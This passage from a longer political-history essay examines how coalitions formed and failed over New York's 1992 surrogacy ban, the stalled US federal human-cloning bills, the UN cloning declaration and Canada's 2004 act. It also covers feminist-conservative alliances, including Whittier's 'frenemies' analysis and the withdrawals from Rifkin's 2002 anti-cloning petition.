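Early in 1987 a bill to regulate surrogacy was moving quietly through the New York legislature. It would have required a judge to approve each contract before the insemination and check that the surrogate had given informed consent. Courts would then have enforced the contract. Infertile parents and surrogates testified for the bill in April. Another proposal, which Brenner and Resnick preferred, would have allowed only authorised non-profit agencies to arrange surrogacy and limited payment to medical expenses and lost wages.

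Religious organisations and women's groups opposed the regulatory bill so strongly that its sponsors withdrew it in June. By then the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a bioethics panel created by Governor Mario Cuomo, was already studying surrogacy. The 1998 article *New York takes proactive approach to ART* says that the legislature, with four surrogacy bills before it, had asked the panel for advice. Public Discourse credits the request to Cuomo. The difference matters a little because Cuomo opposed surrogacy, so an inquiry he had ordered might look less impartial. Scott writes that opponents dominated the panel's hearings. At one, the New York State Coalition on Women's Legislative Issues argued that surrogacy contracts dehumanised women and that consent given before the birth was uninformed.

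The panel deliberated for a year and reported in May 1988. Its members agreed unanimously that the state should prohibit commercial surrogacy, which they said "could not be distinguished from the sale of children". The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2015), which campaigns against surrogacy, later quoted those words in a letter to Cuomo's son Andrew, then governor, who was considering whether to legalise the practice. The panel did not propose to outlaw unpaid surrogacy. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the panel wanted criminal penalties for both surrogates and brokers, but Scott mentions them only for brokers.

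The recommendation also had support outside the Catholic Church. JTA's *Rabbis Back Task Force's Call to Ban Surrogate Motherhood* (1988) reported that two rabbis on the panel backed it. One worked for the American Jewish Committee and the other taught at Yeshiva University.

The report was unanimous, but it did not immediately lead to a law. Kaczmarski lists six widely differing proposals before the legislature in 1988. Senator John Dunne's bill would have legalised payment, but only for an infertile woman and her husband. Another would have prohibited both paid and unpaid surrogacy. Others would have voided the contracts or allowed them under conditions. Dunne's bill stalled in committee, and in March 1989 his counsel said its future depended on how legislators reacted to Governor Cuomo's bill to prohibit the contracts. Cuomo introduced his ban in every session from 1989, but the legislature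 did not pass it for three years.

The Department of Health, part of Cuomo's administration, ended the deadlock in 1992 with a report, *The Business of Surrogate Parenting*. It described a flourishing trade, focused particularly on Keane and urged legislators to pass the governor's bill. By then New York agencies were arranging about 40 percent of the country's surrogacies. The report repeated an allegation that one couple had refused to take twins because they had agreed to only one child. G. Oliver Koppell, an assemblyman who opposed the bill, pointed out that the department had found only three cases with serious problems.

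The Senate passed the ban by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 104 to 39. Helene Weinstein, a Brooklyn Democrat who supported abortion rights, sponsored it in the Assembly. The act made surrogacy contracts void and set criminal penalties for intermediaries. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the law made paid surrogacy punishable by a fine but treated unpaid agreements differently.

The supporters sent their arguments to the Senate or the governor's office in letters and memoranda, which Scott read in the bill's file:

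- The New York State Catholic Conference predicted that a child would suffer "the horrifying realization that his real mother conceived him in order to sell him".
- The state chapter of NOW warned of a "potential erosion of parental, reproductive, and privacy rights of women".
- The National Council for Adoption called Keane's agency a "seedy business".
- The state's Division for Women said surrogacy reinforced the idea that women and children are "chattels".

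The New York Civil Liberties Union, the Women's Bar Association and the state's Council on Children and Families also supported the bill, as did most of the newspapers that wrote editorials about it. The Daily News used the headline "Wanna Buy a Baby?"

### Why the ban passed

The Baby M case gave the campaign a mother the public could picture. It involved almost everything critics of surrogacy feared, including a surrogate with money troubles, a richer couple, an agency that ignored a warning and a newborn whom the police had to seize. A campaign with only statistics would have struggled, since few surrogacies had taken place. Kaczmarski cites an estimate of about 500 surrogate births nationwide over the previous decade.

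The campaign also chose an effective target in brokers, whom its members could condemn without agreeing about the women who signed the contracts. Members disagreed about whether surrogates were victims or free agents who had made a mistake, and most people sympathised with infertile couples, so attacking either group would have lost the campaign support. Some tried to attack Elizabeth Stern. Whitehead's lawyer, Harold Cassidy, told the court that Stern had thought her career too important to bear her own children. Scott found that such hostility to infertile couples did not last. Noel Keane was an especially useful target because his was the only large agency. New Jersey's task force found fourteen agencies, six of which had arranged forty or more surrogacies.

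The size of the trade also explains why opposition to the bill was so weak. The families who had benefited were few and scattered, and they wrote to the governor individually about their children and their warm relations with surrogates. RESOLVE, the national infertility association, had sent a brief to the court in New Jersey, but Scott found no organised opposition in Albany. Most brokers stayed out of the debate, though they had the clearest financial interest in it. Keane even told a newspaper that a court could decide custody if a surrogate changed her mind within 20 or 30 days. Betsy Aigen, who ran a small agency, was the only broker who wrote to oppose the bill.

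It also helped that the bill banned only paid surrogacy. The Catholic Conference objected just as much to unpaid surrogacy, and a bill against both had been available in 1988, but the Conference supported the narrower one. Feminists and civil libertarians could therefore support the ban without forbidding a woman to carry her sister's child without pay.

### Whether it was a moral panic

Scott thinks legislators judged the dangers poorly. She calls the reaction to Baby M a moral panic, a term sociologists use when the public, press and politicians encourage one another to fear something out of proportion to the actual threat. People tend to judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, and Whitehead was easier to remember than the surrogates who had handed over a baby without trouble, although that was the usual outcome. Each time a politician or columnist told the story, the danger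 seemed greater, which gave others a reason to tell it again. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Later critics of the ruling agree with Scott that the threat was exaggerated. DiFonzo and Stern (2011), in *The Children of Baby M*, conclude from research since then that surrogates are generally neither coerced nor exploited.

One possible answer from the ban's defenders is that the public did not panic. In May 1987, at the height of the publicity, Pollitt reported that every poll so far had shown overwhelming approval of Sorkow's ruling. This counts against Scott's account, which depends on widespread alarm, though reporters at the trial did notice growing sympathy for Whitehead. But the polls may show only that people thought the Sterns should have the child, as the Supreme Court also did. The polls are also a problem for the ban's defenders, because they suggest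 that activists, clergy and editors led the campaign and that most voters had not asked for it.

New York also acted slowly, which counts against panic as an explanation. Scott advises legislators who face a panic to hold hearings, appoint a task force and let time pass. New York did all three. Its panel studied the question for a year, and the legislature acted four years after the New Jersey ruling, when the case was no longer news. Scott might reply that the process was one-sided, since opponents dominated the hearings and the panel's report repeatedly discussed Baby M. That is a fair criticism of the evidence the panel heard, but one-sided evidence is different from panic and does not explain why the legislature waited until 1992. The Health Department's campaign against one businessman better explains the timing.

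Scott's evidence that surrogates rarely regret their decision also does not address the corruption objection. The New Jersey court accepted that surrogacy might satisfy everyone involved in a particular case, but still thought it could degrade other women. Scott concedes that nobody can measure whether a market in pregnancy changes how people value women and children. Her evidence does count against the campaign's predictions of widespread coercion and regret, which probably persuaded more legislators than the corruption objection did.

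Scott has a separate explanation for the unity of the women's groups. Many feminists had found surrogacy a hard question early in the trial, but hardly any publicly opposed the ban when legislators took it up. She suggests this was what Kuran calls a reputational cascade, in which people hide an unpopular opinion to avoid disapproval, their silence makes the majority look larger, and dissent becomes even riskier. A feminist who defended the contracts in 1987 might have seemed to be siding with Keane against a grieving mother.

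This is plausible, but Scott offers little direct evidence that anyone kept quiet for this reason. Some feminists did speak up. Lori Andrews publicly supported Sorkow's decision, and a writer in the feminist newspaper Off Our Backs argued that Whitehead should keep her promise. Chesler remembers pressure from feminists on the other side, who accused her of biological determinism and romanticising motherhood. A simpler explanation is that feminists who had doubts about the ban cared less about surrogacy than those who supported it, and saw no reason to spend time lobbying for brokers. Either explanation would mean the women's groups were less united than their letters to the governor suggested.

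The Baby M case alone does not easily explain New York's ban, because California responded differently to it. California legislators also had a bill before them when Sorkow ruled, and Californians read about the same trial. But according to Markens, in *Surrogate Motherhood and the Politics of Reproduction*, New York reached a consensus that surrogacy was baby-selling and banned it, while California treated it as a remedy for the hardship of childlessness and permitted it. In both states, people on opposing sides appealed to much the same principles, women's choice and the best interests of the child.

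The national panic and the feminist arguments should have pushed both states the same way, but New York also had a governor who reintroduced his ban every year, a health department that campaigned for it and women's groups that lobbied on the same side as the Church. The publicity helped them stop the regulatory bill in 1987, but they needed five more years to get a ban.

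## Deciding how much to ban in the human cloning debate

New York's campaigners could agree on a surrogacy ban because their bill covered only paid surrogacy. Members of Congress who wanted to ban human cloning started with much more agreement but passed no law. In May 2001, 89 percent of Americans told Gallup that the law should not allow the cloning of humans, according to National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001). Almost every member of Congress and, at least officially, the biotechnology industry opposed cloning babies too. The bills failed because their sponsors disagreed about whether the law should also stop scientists from cloning embryos for research.

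### What each bill would have banned

The first bills appeared within about a year of the news of Dolly. The New Atlantis reports that Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, proposed a civil penalty of up to $5,000 in March 1997, and that Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, proposed a $1 million fine early in 1998. In February 1998 Senate Republicans tried to bring up a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. They needed three-fifths of the Senate to overcome a filibuster but lost 42 to 54, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00010*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that all 42 votes came from Republicans who opposed abortion.

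Around the beginning of 2001, two teams of scientists announced they would try to clone a person, and Congress took up the question again. Members introduced twelve bills over the next two years. NIH's *Legislative Updates* counts seven that would have banned only reproductive cloning and five that would have banned research cloning as well.

Four of the twelve bills mattered most. In the House, Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the broad ban. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, proposed the narrow one. In the Senate, the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2002), sponsored by Sam Brownback of Kansas, copied the text that the House had passed. Feinstein and Edward Kennedy had already used the same title for their narrow bill, the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001).

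The rival bills could share a title because their sponsors defined human cloning differently. The Weldon and Brownback bills would have made it a crime to put the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg and produce a living organism "at any stage of development". Feinstein and Kennedy defined human cloning as placing the result in a uterus, so keeping the embryo in a dish would not have counted.

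| | Weldon–Stupak (House) and Brownback (Senate) | Greenwood–Deutsch (House) | Feinstein–Kennedy (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offence | Making a cloned embryo | Using cloning to start a pregnancy, or with that intent | Placing a cloned embryo in a uterus |
| Research cloning | Illegal | Legal for scientists who register with the government | Legal under federal ethics rules for research on people |
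| Shipping and imports | Illegal for cloned embryos and any product derived from them | Illegal if meant for a pregnancy | Illegal if meant for a pregnancy |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Civil penalty | If the offender profits, at least $1 million and up to twice the gain | Up to $1 million or twice the gain, whichever is more | $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is more |
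| State laws | No provision | Overrides new state laws that differ | Overrides inconsistent state laws |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years | None |

The bills carried nearly the same penalties, so the dispute was about how much to ban. Under Greenwood's bill, even a scientist who failed to register could face the same ten years in prison.

Some of the minor provisions made agreement harder. In the House debate in the Congressional Record (2001), John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, warned that the import ban would stop Americans from legally receiving a cancer cure if foreign scientists used cloning to develop it. James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who managed the Weldon bill, objected that Greenwood's would stop states from passing stricter laws. He also opposed the expiry date, arguing that the moral objections to cloning would be the same in ten years and Congress would have to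 repeat the debate.

Supporters of research later gave up the clause that overrode state laws. In May 2002 Feinstein and Kennedy joined two Republicans, Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch, on a new bill, the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2002* (2002), which left out that clause but still allowed research cloning.

### The House votes for the broad ban

On July 31, 2001, the House rejected Greenwood's bill as a substitute for Weldon's by 249 votes to 178. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, then proposed to exempt cloning used to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, diabetes, cancer and other conditions, but her proposal lost by 251 to 175. The House passed the Weldon bill later that day by 265 to 162.

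Bernie Sanders, the socialist from Vermont, and Tom DeLay, the conservative Republican whip from Texas, voted the same way all three times. That week, a column on the Center for Genetics and Society's website argued that people should take their agreement seriously. It pointed out that conservatives usually oppose regulating private industry, but the Weldon bill put them at odds with the biotechnology companies. Willing (2001) reported in *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* that activists on both sides of the abortion dispute had lobbied for the bill.

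The left added few votes. Two hundred Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents supported the final bill. The Center for Genetics and Society found that most of these Democrats represented conservative or blue-collar districts and that only twelve were liberals, eight of them with perfect voting records on abortion rights. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) credits left-wing lobbyists with persuading almost 20 Democrats who favoured abortion rights. Even if 20 supporters had voted against it, the bill would have passed by 245 to 182.

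Only 20 members voted for Greenwood's substitute and then, after it failed, for Weldon's bill. The other 158 who had backed Greenwood's substitute then voted against Weldon's bill, the only ban on cloned babies still before them. Four members opposed both, including Ron Paul, the Texas libertarian.

The House repeated this sequence in February 2003. The anti-abortion group Human Life Action records that members rejected Greenwood's substitute by 231 to 174. They then passed Weldon's bill by 241 to 155, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*. The Senate did not vote on cloning in either Congress.

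### Why supporters of the broad ban refused a narrow one

Greenwood predicted this outcome during the 2001 debate, saying, "We will have done nothing." He said he had told House leaders months earlier that they could ban reproductive cloning if the bill covered nothing else, but that a bill drawn into the argument over stem cells would die in the Senate.

His opponents could reply that they had no need to settle for less in 2001 because they had the votes for a broad ban. A better test came in June 2007, after Democrats had won control of the House. Diana DeGette of Colorado brought up a narrow ban with no broad bill competing against it. She used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed 204 to 213, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007). ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows that Republicans opposed it 182 to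 14. UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007) reports that Weldon told a reporter "half a loaf is worse" than no loaf at all.

Weldon's allies rejected a ban that covered only the transfer of cloned embryos to a uterus, mainly because of the "clone-and-kill" objection. In the 2007 House debate on DeGette's bill, Joseph Pitts, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the bill would create a class of human beings "that must be killed under the law". DeGette thought her opponents' position defied logic, because they said they were against cloning yet wanted to defeat a ban on cloned babies in order to protect cloned embryos.

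Neither of them described the effect quite accurately. The bill did not require anyone to destroy embryos, and a laboratory could have kept them frozen. But it would have criminalized the only act that could save them, and someone who believes an embryo is a person cannot easily vote for that. Defeating the bill saved no embryos, though, because scientists could already legally clone and destroy them. By refusing to support it, Weldon's side avoided endorsing research cloning and could still use the public's dislike of cloned babies to argue for a broader ban later.

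In 2001 Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, offered a bill that avoided part of the objection. It would have punished anyone who carried out a cloning procedure intending to implant the result. The New Atlantis notes that Kerns's bill did not require scientists to destroy cloned embryos, unlike the bills it calls "clone-and-kill." Anti-abortion members did not unite behind it, and Kerns himself cosponsored Weldon's bill, as the U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress* shows. This suggests that they objected more to research cloning itself than to how a narrow ban would work.

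They also had a practical argument that did not depend on the embryo's moral status. Sensenbrenner warned that laboratories would build up stocks of cloned embryos that no one could track. A doctor could then transfer one to a woman in private, and the authorities would discover the crime only once she was pregnant. They would then have to decide whom to punish, and could not prevent the birth without an abortion. Lofgren answered that this meant banning research because somebody might break another law, and that by the same reasoning Congress should ban petri dishes.

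Lofgren's comparison is unfair because a petri dish has thousands of other uses, while a cloned embryo is the one thing an offender would need. Sensenbrenner was right that Greenwood's bill registered scientists but did not track their embryos. But this weakness was at least as good a reason for a stricter register as for a ban. The practical argument could persuade a supporter of abortion rights who distrusted the industry, but it could not show that research cloning was wrong.

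The narrow bills raised a further problem for feminists. Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, said DeGette's bill could send a woman to prison for carrying a cloned child. DeGette replied that Weldon's bill could do the same, which Weldon denied.

### Why supporters of research refused the broad ban

Feinstein made the medical case at a February 2002 hearing, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning* (2002). More than 50,000 Americans were waiting for organ transplants, she said, and over 5,000 died each year before getting the organs or tissue they needed. If doctors could make an embryo from a patient's own cell, they might obtain stem cells from it and grow tissue that the patient's body would not reject.

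Weldon, who had treated patients with diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, replied at the hearing that this was still only a theory. Nobody had yet cured even a sick mouse this way, and he thought talk of enormous potential gave patients and their families false hope. Sensenbrenner had earlier cited testimony from Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, that a clone is not an exact copy of the person who supplied the nucleus, so that person's body might reject the tissue anyway.

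Most scientific authorities agreed with Feinstein on what the law should allow. A National Academies panel wanted research cloning to remain legal but recommended an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, which Congress might reconsider within five years if new evidence justified it (Congressional Research Service, 2003). On April 10, 2002, the day President Bush endorsed Brownback's bill, 40 Nobel laureates announced their opposition to it (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

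Hatch's support shows that not all opponents of abortion accepted the case against research cloning. He called himself an "unabashed pro-life conservative" at the hearing, but told National Journal that it would be terrible to refuse help to sick children "because of an ethical concept". Greenwood said he respected the Catholic belief that life begins at fertilisation but did not think Congress should write it into law. He found it even stranger to extend that belief to a skin cell dividing in a dish.

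The Center for Genetics and Society thinks many supporters of abortion rights also hesitated to question research cloning for a tactical reason, fearing that doing so would raise the legal standing of embryos.

Companies and scientists could also do without a law. In 1998 the biotechnology industry officially supported the narrow ban, but by the Center's account it made no effort to pass it after Republicans lost the vote on their own ban. Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrow ban, told the Senate there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow". A deadlock kept research cloning legal, which was what the industry most wanted, and no reputable scientist was then trying to clone a baby. Weldon's side disliked having no ban much more than the industry did, but still preferred it to a narrow one. Because both sides would accept having no law, general agreement against cloning babies was not enough to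 pass a ban.

### The proposal for a moratorium on research

The Center for Genetics and Society, whose leaders supported abortion rights, tried to find a position between the two camps. In March 2002 it asked Senate leaders for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and an indefinite moratorium on research cloning, in a letter with about 100 signatures. Leonard (2002) reported in *Coalition Urges a Ban on All Human Cloning* that the signers included leaders of Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club and the executive director of Physicians for Human Rights. More than 100 women's health advocates, led by Judy Norsigian, wanted a five-year moratorium, mainly because of the risks to women who would provide eggs.

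A moratorium suited these groups because they could support it without endorsing an embryo's right to life. People who think it wrong to destroy an embryo have no reason to set a time limit on the ban, while those who worry about patents, designed babies or the health of egg providers may want only enough time to write rules. Richard Hayes, the Center's director, saw no contradiction in supporting a woman's right to end a pregnancy while opposing the creation of genetic duplicates.

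None of the bills then before the Senate contained a moratorium on research, and Brownback, Kennedy and Feinstein all rejected the idea. Michael Werner of the Biotechnology Industry Organization said such a moratorium was "a ban on research". Daniel Perry, who ran the Alliance for Aging Research, called it a way for senators to stop the work without voting to make it a crime. He said nobody could ask a girl with diabetes to wait five or ten years.

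Werner's complaint was a fair criticism of the Center's letter, because an indefinite moratorium would have required scientists to win a second political battle before they could start work. It was a less fair criticism of Norsigian's moratorium, which had an end date.

Brownback's refusal is harder to explain, since he had proposed a moratorium himself. In November 2001 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had cloned a human embryo. Brownback responded by trying to add a six-month halt on all cloning to a pensions bill, and defended it in the Congressional Record's *Moratorium on Cloning* (2001). A short halt before a permanent ban was consistent with his view of the embryo, but a moratorium as the final settlement would have implied that destroying cloned embryos might become acceptable. He also had reason to think he could win outright. In late March his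 bill and Feinstein's each seemed to be a few votes short of a majority, and Bush endorsed Brownback's soon afterwards.

By June neither side had enough votes. Brownback and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who supported abortion rights, began testing support for a moratorium, while Specter and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, considered tighter controls on research. On June 10 Hayes (2002), in *Break the Cloning Deadlock*, urged both sides to compromise. Two days later the talks collapsed. NIH records that the Democratic majority leader, Tom Daschle, offered to bring cloning legislation to the floor without amendments, and that Brownback refused. Brownback then tried to add a ban on patents for cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate, which excluded his amendment.

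On July 10 the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, recommended something close to what the Center had proposed. The council's members unanimously supported a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. Ten also wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven wanted the research to proceed under regulation. If the report had come out in March, it might have given undecided senators a respectable compromise to vote for, but by July both parties had committed to their own bills.

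In hindsight, a moratorium would probably have done patients little harm. A four-year moratorium would have ended in 2006 and a five-year one in 2007. Mitalipov's team did not obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013, and in 2007 scientists in Japan and Wisconsin had made similar cells from adult skin without using eggs or embryos. To avoid a moratorium, supporters of the research gave up a permanent ban on cloned babies. Nobody could have known in 2002 how the research would turn out, and it might have moved faster with federal money.

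### The same split at the United Nations

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Every government opposed reproductive cloning, so the two countries expected quick agreement and wanted to leave the dispute over research cloning for later. The United States, the Holy See and their allies refused for the same reason as Weldon. They thought a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning would imply approval of cloning embryos and destroying them.

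By autumn 2003 delegates had two rival texts. Costa Rica's called for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium's would have banned reproductive cloning everywhere and let each government decide whether to ban research cloning, suspend it or regulate it. Belgium's text therefore allowed the American left's moratorium, but it gave governments that wanted to stop research cloning in other countries no way to do so.

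On November 6, 2003, the Assembly's legal committee voted to postpone the question for two years rather than choose between the texts. The motion came from Iran on behalf of Islamic states and passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The full Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. When delegates met again in 2004, the two sides were no closer. Costa Rica's proposal had many supporters, but a treaty on those terms would have had little effect if countries that permitted research cloning did not join. The delegates abandoned the treaty and began work on a declaration, using a text from Italy.

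The General Assembly adopted the declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. As quoted in The New Atlantis, it asks governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning can read this as a condemnation of all cloning, while a government that considers the research compatible with human dignity can read it as no restriction. The declaration is not binding. Germany and France had begun the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Britain also voted against it and continued to allow research cloning.

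The supporters of a total ban won the vote on scope, but they had to give up legal force to do so. The United Nations still has no treaty against reproductive cloning, the one practice that every government had been ready to forbid in 2001.

### Canada's broad ban

Canada's Parliament passed the kind of ban that Weldon wanted. The Assisted Human Reproduction Act, which became law in March 2004, makes it a crime to create a human clone by any technique or to transplant one into a person, an animal or an artificial device. Offenders face a fine of up to C$500,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. The American bills had the same maximum prison term.

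The Center for Genetics and Society says the United States failed where other countries succeeded because it had sharper divisions over abortion and a stronger biotechnology lobby. Canada's milder divisions and weaker lobby probably helped it pass its law, and so did its system of government. A Canadian government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its own bills, whereas a US bill usually needs 60 votes in a separately elected Senate. Even so, the Canadian law came long after a royal commission recommended legislation on reproductive technology in 1993, and earlier bills had lapsed.

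The act also banned paying surrogates and egg providers, as some feminists had long wanted. It let licensed scientists do research on embryos left over from IVF, so they could still get stem cells from these embryos, though not from cloned ones. Some opponents of abortion fought the bill because it allowed this research, so the act only partly reflected their view of the embryo.

American scientists had no such assurance. In August 2001, nine days after the House passed Weldon's bill, Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists who had just lost public money for new lines had good reason to see a ban on cloned embryos as another step in the same campaign. Weldon's bill left privately funded research on IVF embryos alone, as Sensenbrenner repeatedly pointed out, but it offered researchers nothing in return for the ban on cloning embryos.

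Canada made every form of human cloning a crime in 2004. It did not try to extend this ban to other countries, and in 2005 it voted against the United Nations declaration on human cloning.

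## Choosing partners, signatures and forms of cooperation

Left-wing American critics of cloning had trouble with their allies as well as with the scope of the ban. Early in 2002, dozens of writers, academics and activists signed a statement supporting a ban on research cloning. Within weeks, anti-abortion campaigners were using the left's support in their own appeals, and some signers withdrew their names. Campaigners who agree on a law still have to decide how openly to work together, and their own supporters may punish them for their choice.

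### Four ways to cooperate

In parallel work, each group campaigns for the same law in its own name and for its own reasons, as feminists and religious conservatives did when they filed separate briefs in the Baby M case. Opponents of research cloning organised their parallel work more deliberately. In April 2002 National Journal described three separate camps that kept in touch through e-mail and small meetings. Anti-abortion groups had formed Americans to Ban Cloning. Bill Kristol, editor of the conservative Weekly Standard, led Stop Human Cloning, which concentrated on designer babies and had an affiliate that ran television advertisements. Left-wing critics of biotechnology had their own coalition, with only a handful of lobbyists.

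The National Right to Life Committee, which had led the early opposition to cloning, publicly played down its role so that environmentalists and feminists could approach liberal senators. Richard Doerflinger of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops said that the left-wing groups added a way of arguing "that does not rely on the pro-life argument". A Democrat could accept a warning about unregulated technology without seeming to accept the Church's view of the embryo.

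The other forms are more visible. People can sign a joint statement, lobby legislators together or set up a shared organisation.

| Form | What the partners gain | What it can cost them with their own supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Each side reaches politicians who would not listen to the other | Little at first, but neither side controls how the other uses its support |
| Joint statement | Famous names and press coverage for almost no money | Signers have to answer for the whole text and for whatever others do with it |
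| Joint lobbying | Legislators can see for themselves that the demand crosses party lines | Members see their representative beside an opponent |
| Shared organisation | A lasting campaign with one name and one demand | Members have to accept a single scope for the ban, and leaving is a public event |

### Whittier's "frenemies"

In *Frenemies*, the sociologist Nancy Whittier (2018) studied how American feminists and conservatives dealt with each other in three campaigns about sexual violence. She calls feminist and conservative opponents of pornography "collaborative adversaries". Campaigners against child sexual abuse practised what she calls "narrow neutrality": they treated the issue as nonpolitical, so nobody had to support it as a feminist or a conservative. She attributes the Violence Against Women Act to an "ambivalent alliance".

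Whittier's earlier article *Rethinking Coalitions* uses "collaborative adversaries" for groups that share a goal but oppose each other's wider movement. It keeps "coalition" for groups whose beliefs are compatible or at least neutral towards each other. By these definitions, the Catholic Conference and the NOW chapter that both lobbied for New York's surrogacy ban were collaborative adversaries. Such groups risk being called traitors by their own side, so they keep their distance from each other, for example by meeting only in private, campaigning in different places or working through different politicians.

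Her main example is a model city ordinance that the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted in 1983. It would have let women sue the makers and distributors of pornography for violating their civil rights. In Minneapolis, feminists campaigned for it and conservatives mostly stayed away. The council passed it, but the mayor vetoed it. In Indianapolis, Beulah Coughenour, a Republican opponent of feminism, sponsored it. Conservative groups brought their members to the vote, while local feminists stayed away. MacKinnon helped with the wording and the witnesses, but so quietly that some councillors took her for a conservative. Coughenour still called working with radical feminists "very dangerous", and MacKinnon had to defend herself repeatedly to other feminists.

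After the courts struck down the Indianapolis ordinance, conservatives went back to seeking tougher enforcement of obscenity law. The feminists opposed this because obscenity law ignores harm to women. For a few years conservative witnesses in Washington had borrowed feminist language about that harm, but they dropped it as the feminist campaign weakened. Each side sent thirteen witnesses to Congress between 1981 and 1991, but twelve of the conservatives represented organisations, compared with four of the feminists. The conservatives also had better connections in the Reagan administration. Whittier concludes that when adversaries collaborate, the result usually favours the stronger side.

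Feminists had more influence over the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. Whittier recounts in *Carceral and Intersectional Feminism in Congress* that staff of Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, wrote the bill in close cooperation with NOW's legal defence fund, and that Orrin Hatch co-sponsored it. Supporters described violence against women as a gendered crime, which feminists could understand as a statement about male power and conservatives as a reason to be tough on criminals. Congress passed the act almost unanimously and renewed it twice with little dissent.

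But the description left out much of what the feminists wanted, including provisions for immigrants, Native Americans and same-sex partners. Congress often sent these provisions to separate committees and debated them as questions of immigration or tribal sovereignty. *The Violence Against Women Act and Ambivalent Alliances*, the book's chapter on the act, says that conservative activists outside Congress had opposed it even while conservative legislators supported it. By 2011 those activists had gained influence through the Tea Party, feminists were pressing harder for the omitted groups, and the agreement became unstable. In 2019 Whittier told her college that the alliance might be breaking down (Smith College's *Prof. Whittier* (2019)).

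Partners can therefore use an ambiguous description to pass a law, as Sunstein's theory of agreement without shared reasons would predict, but the description helps them little when one of them wants to extend the law. Surrogacy and cloning are also harder to treat as neutral than child abuse, because both raise questions about pregnancy or embryos that remind people of abortion.

### Rifkin's petition

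On January 23, 2002, Jeremy Rifkin released a statement in which people described as progressives endorsed the kind of law that conservatives were sponsoring. Unusually for a joint statement, it did not combine signatures from the left and the right. Many of the signers came to regret the statement.

Rifkin's organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, reproduces the statement in its *Anti-Cloning Initiative*. In the first sentence, the signers support legislation to prohibit cloning human embryos "for either medical experimentation or for giving birth to a human being". They acknowledge that they may differ on "reproductive issues", then object to a market in women's eggs, patents on cloned embryos and commercial eugenics. The statement does not mention Senator Brownback, his bill or its prison sentences, and it does not discuss the diseases that scientists hoped to treat.

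Sources disagree about how many people signed. Rifkin gave the number as 67 in The Nation, his ally Wesley J. Smith gave it as 68 in the Washington Examiner, and the Foundation gives it as 64, though its list contains 65 names, including Rifkin's. The list omits Stanley Aronowitz and Quentin Young, whom a magazine named as signers with second thoughts, so the lower figure may partly reflect withdrawals.

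The signers included Naomi Klein, Norman Mailer, Howard Zinn and Judy Norsigian, who was the campaign's main link to the women's health movement. Some signers were not on the left, including Smith and the historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese, who had voted for George W. Bush. Most signers listed the university or organisation where they worked, but their signatures did not commit those institutions.

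The New York Times reported the statement the next day as a sign that some supporters of abortion rights were leaning right on cloning. The statement also went into the record of a Senate hearing (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-812*). On the national television programme Meet the Press, Brownback spoke of his allies among "environmental groups" and of "the commodification of the human species", a phrase Rifkin could have used. In advertisements meant to put pressure on North Dakota's two Democratic senators, Byron Dorgan and Kent Conrad, the National Right to Life Committee said that "a broad coalition of environmental organizations, women's health organizations" and others outside the pro-life movement supported Brownback's bill.

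This was an exaggeration. Several of the left's organisations wanted a moratorium on research cloning, which Brownback's bill did not offer. The largest ones, including NOW, Planned Parenthood and the Sierra Club, had not taken a side. South Dakota Right to Life's *New Right to Life Radio Ads Says Senators Johnson and Daschle* shows the same method in another state. Its publicity against Senator Tim Johnson relied on lawyers at the International Center for Technology Assessment, which it called nonpartisan although the Center belonged to the left's coalition.

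### Why signers withdrew

Nearly everything known about the withdrawals comes from *Sins of Petition*, an article written in the spring of 2002 for The American Prospect, a liberal magazine that wanted research cloning to stay legal. The article calls Rifkin a "media-savvy technophobe", but it quotes the signers directly, and their explanations fall into a few groups.

Some signatories had barely looked at the text. Neither the sociologist Aronowitz nor the political scientist Benjamin Barber could remember signing. Aronowitz said that if he had, he had "acted too hastily" while dealing with a hundred e-mails a day. Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, said the statement was "kind of subtle and I misread it", and later signed a petition defending research cloning. His excuse is weak, given the statement's first sentence, although a hurried reader could easily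 have missed that it meant prison for scientists.

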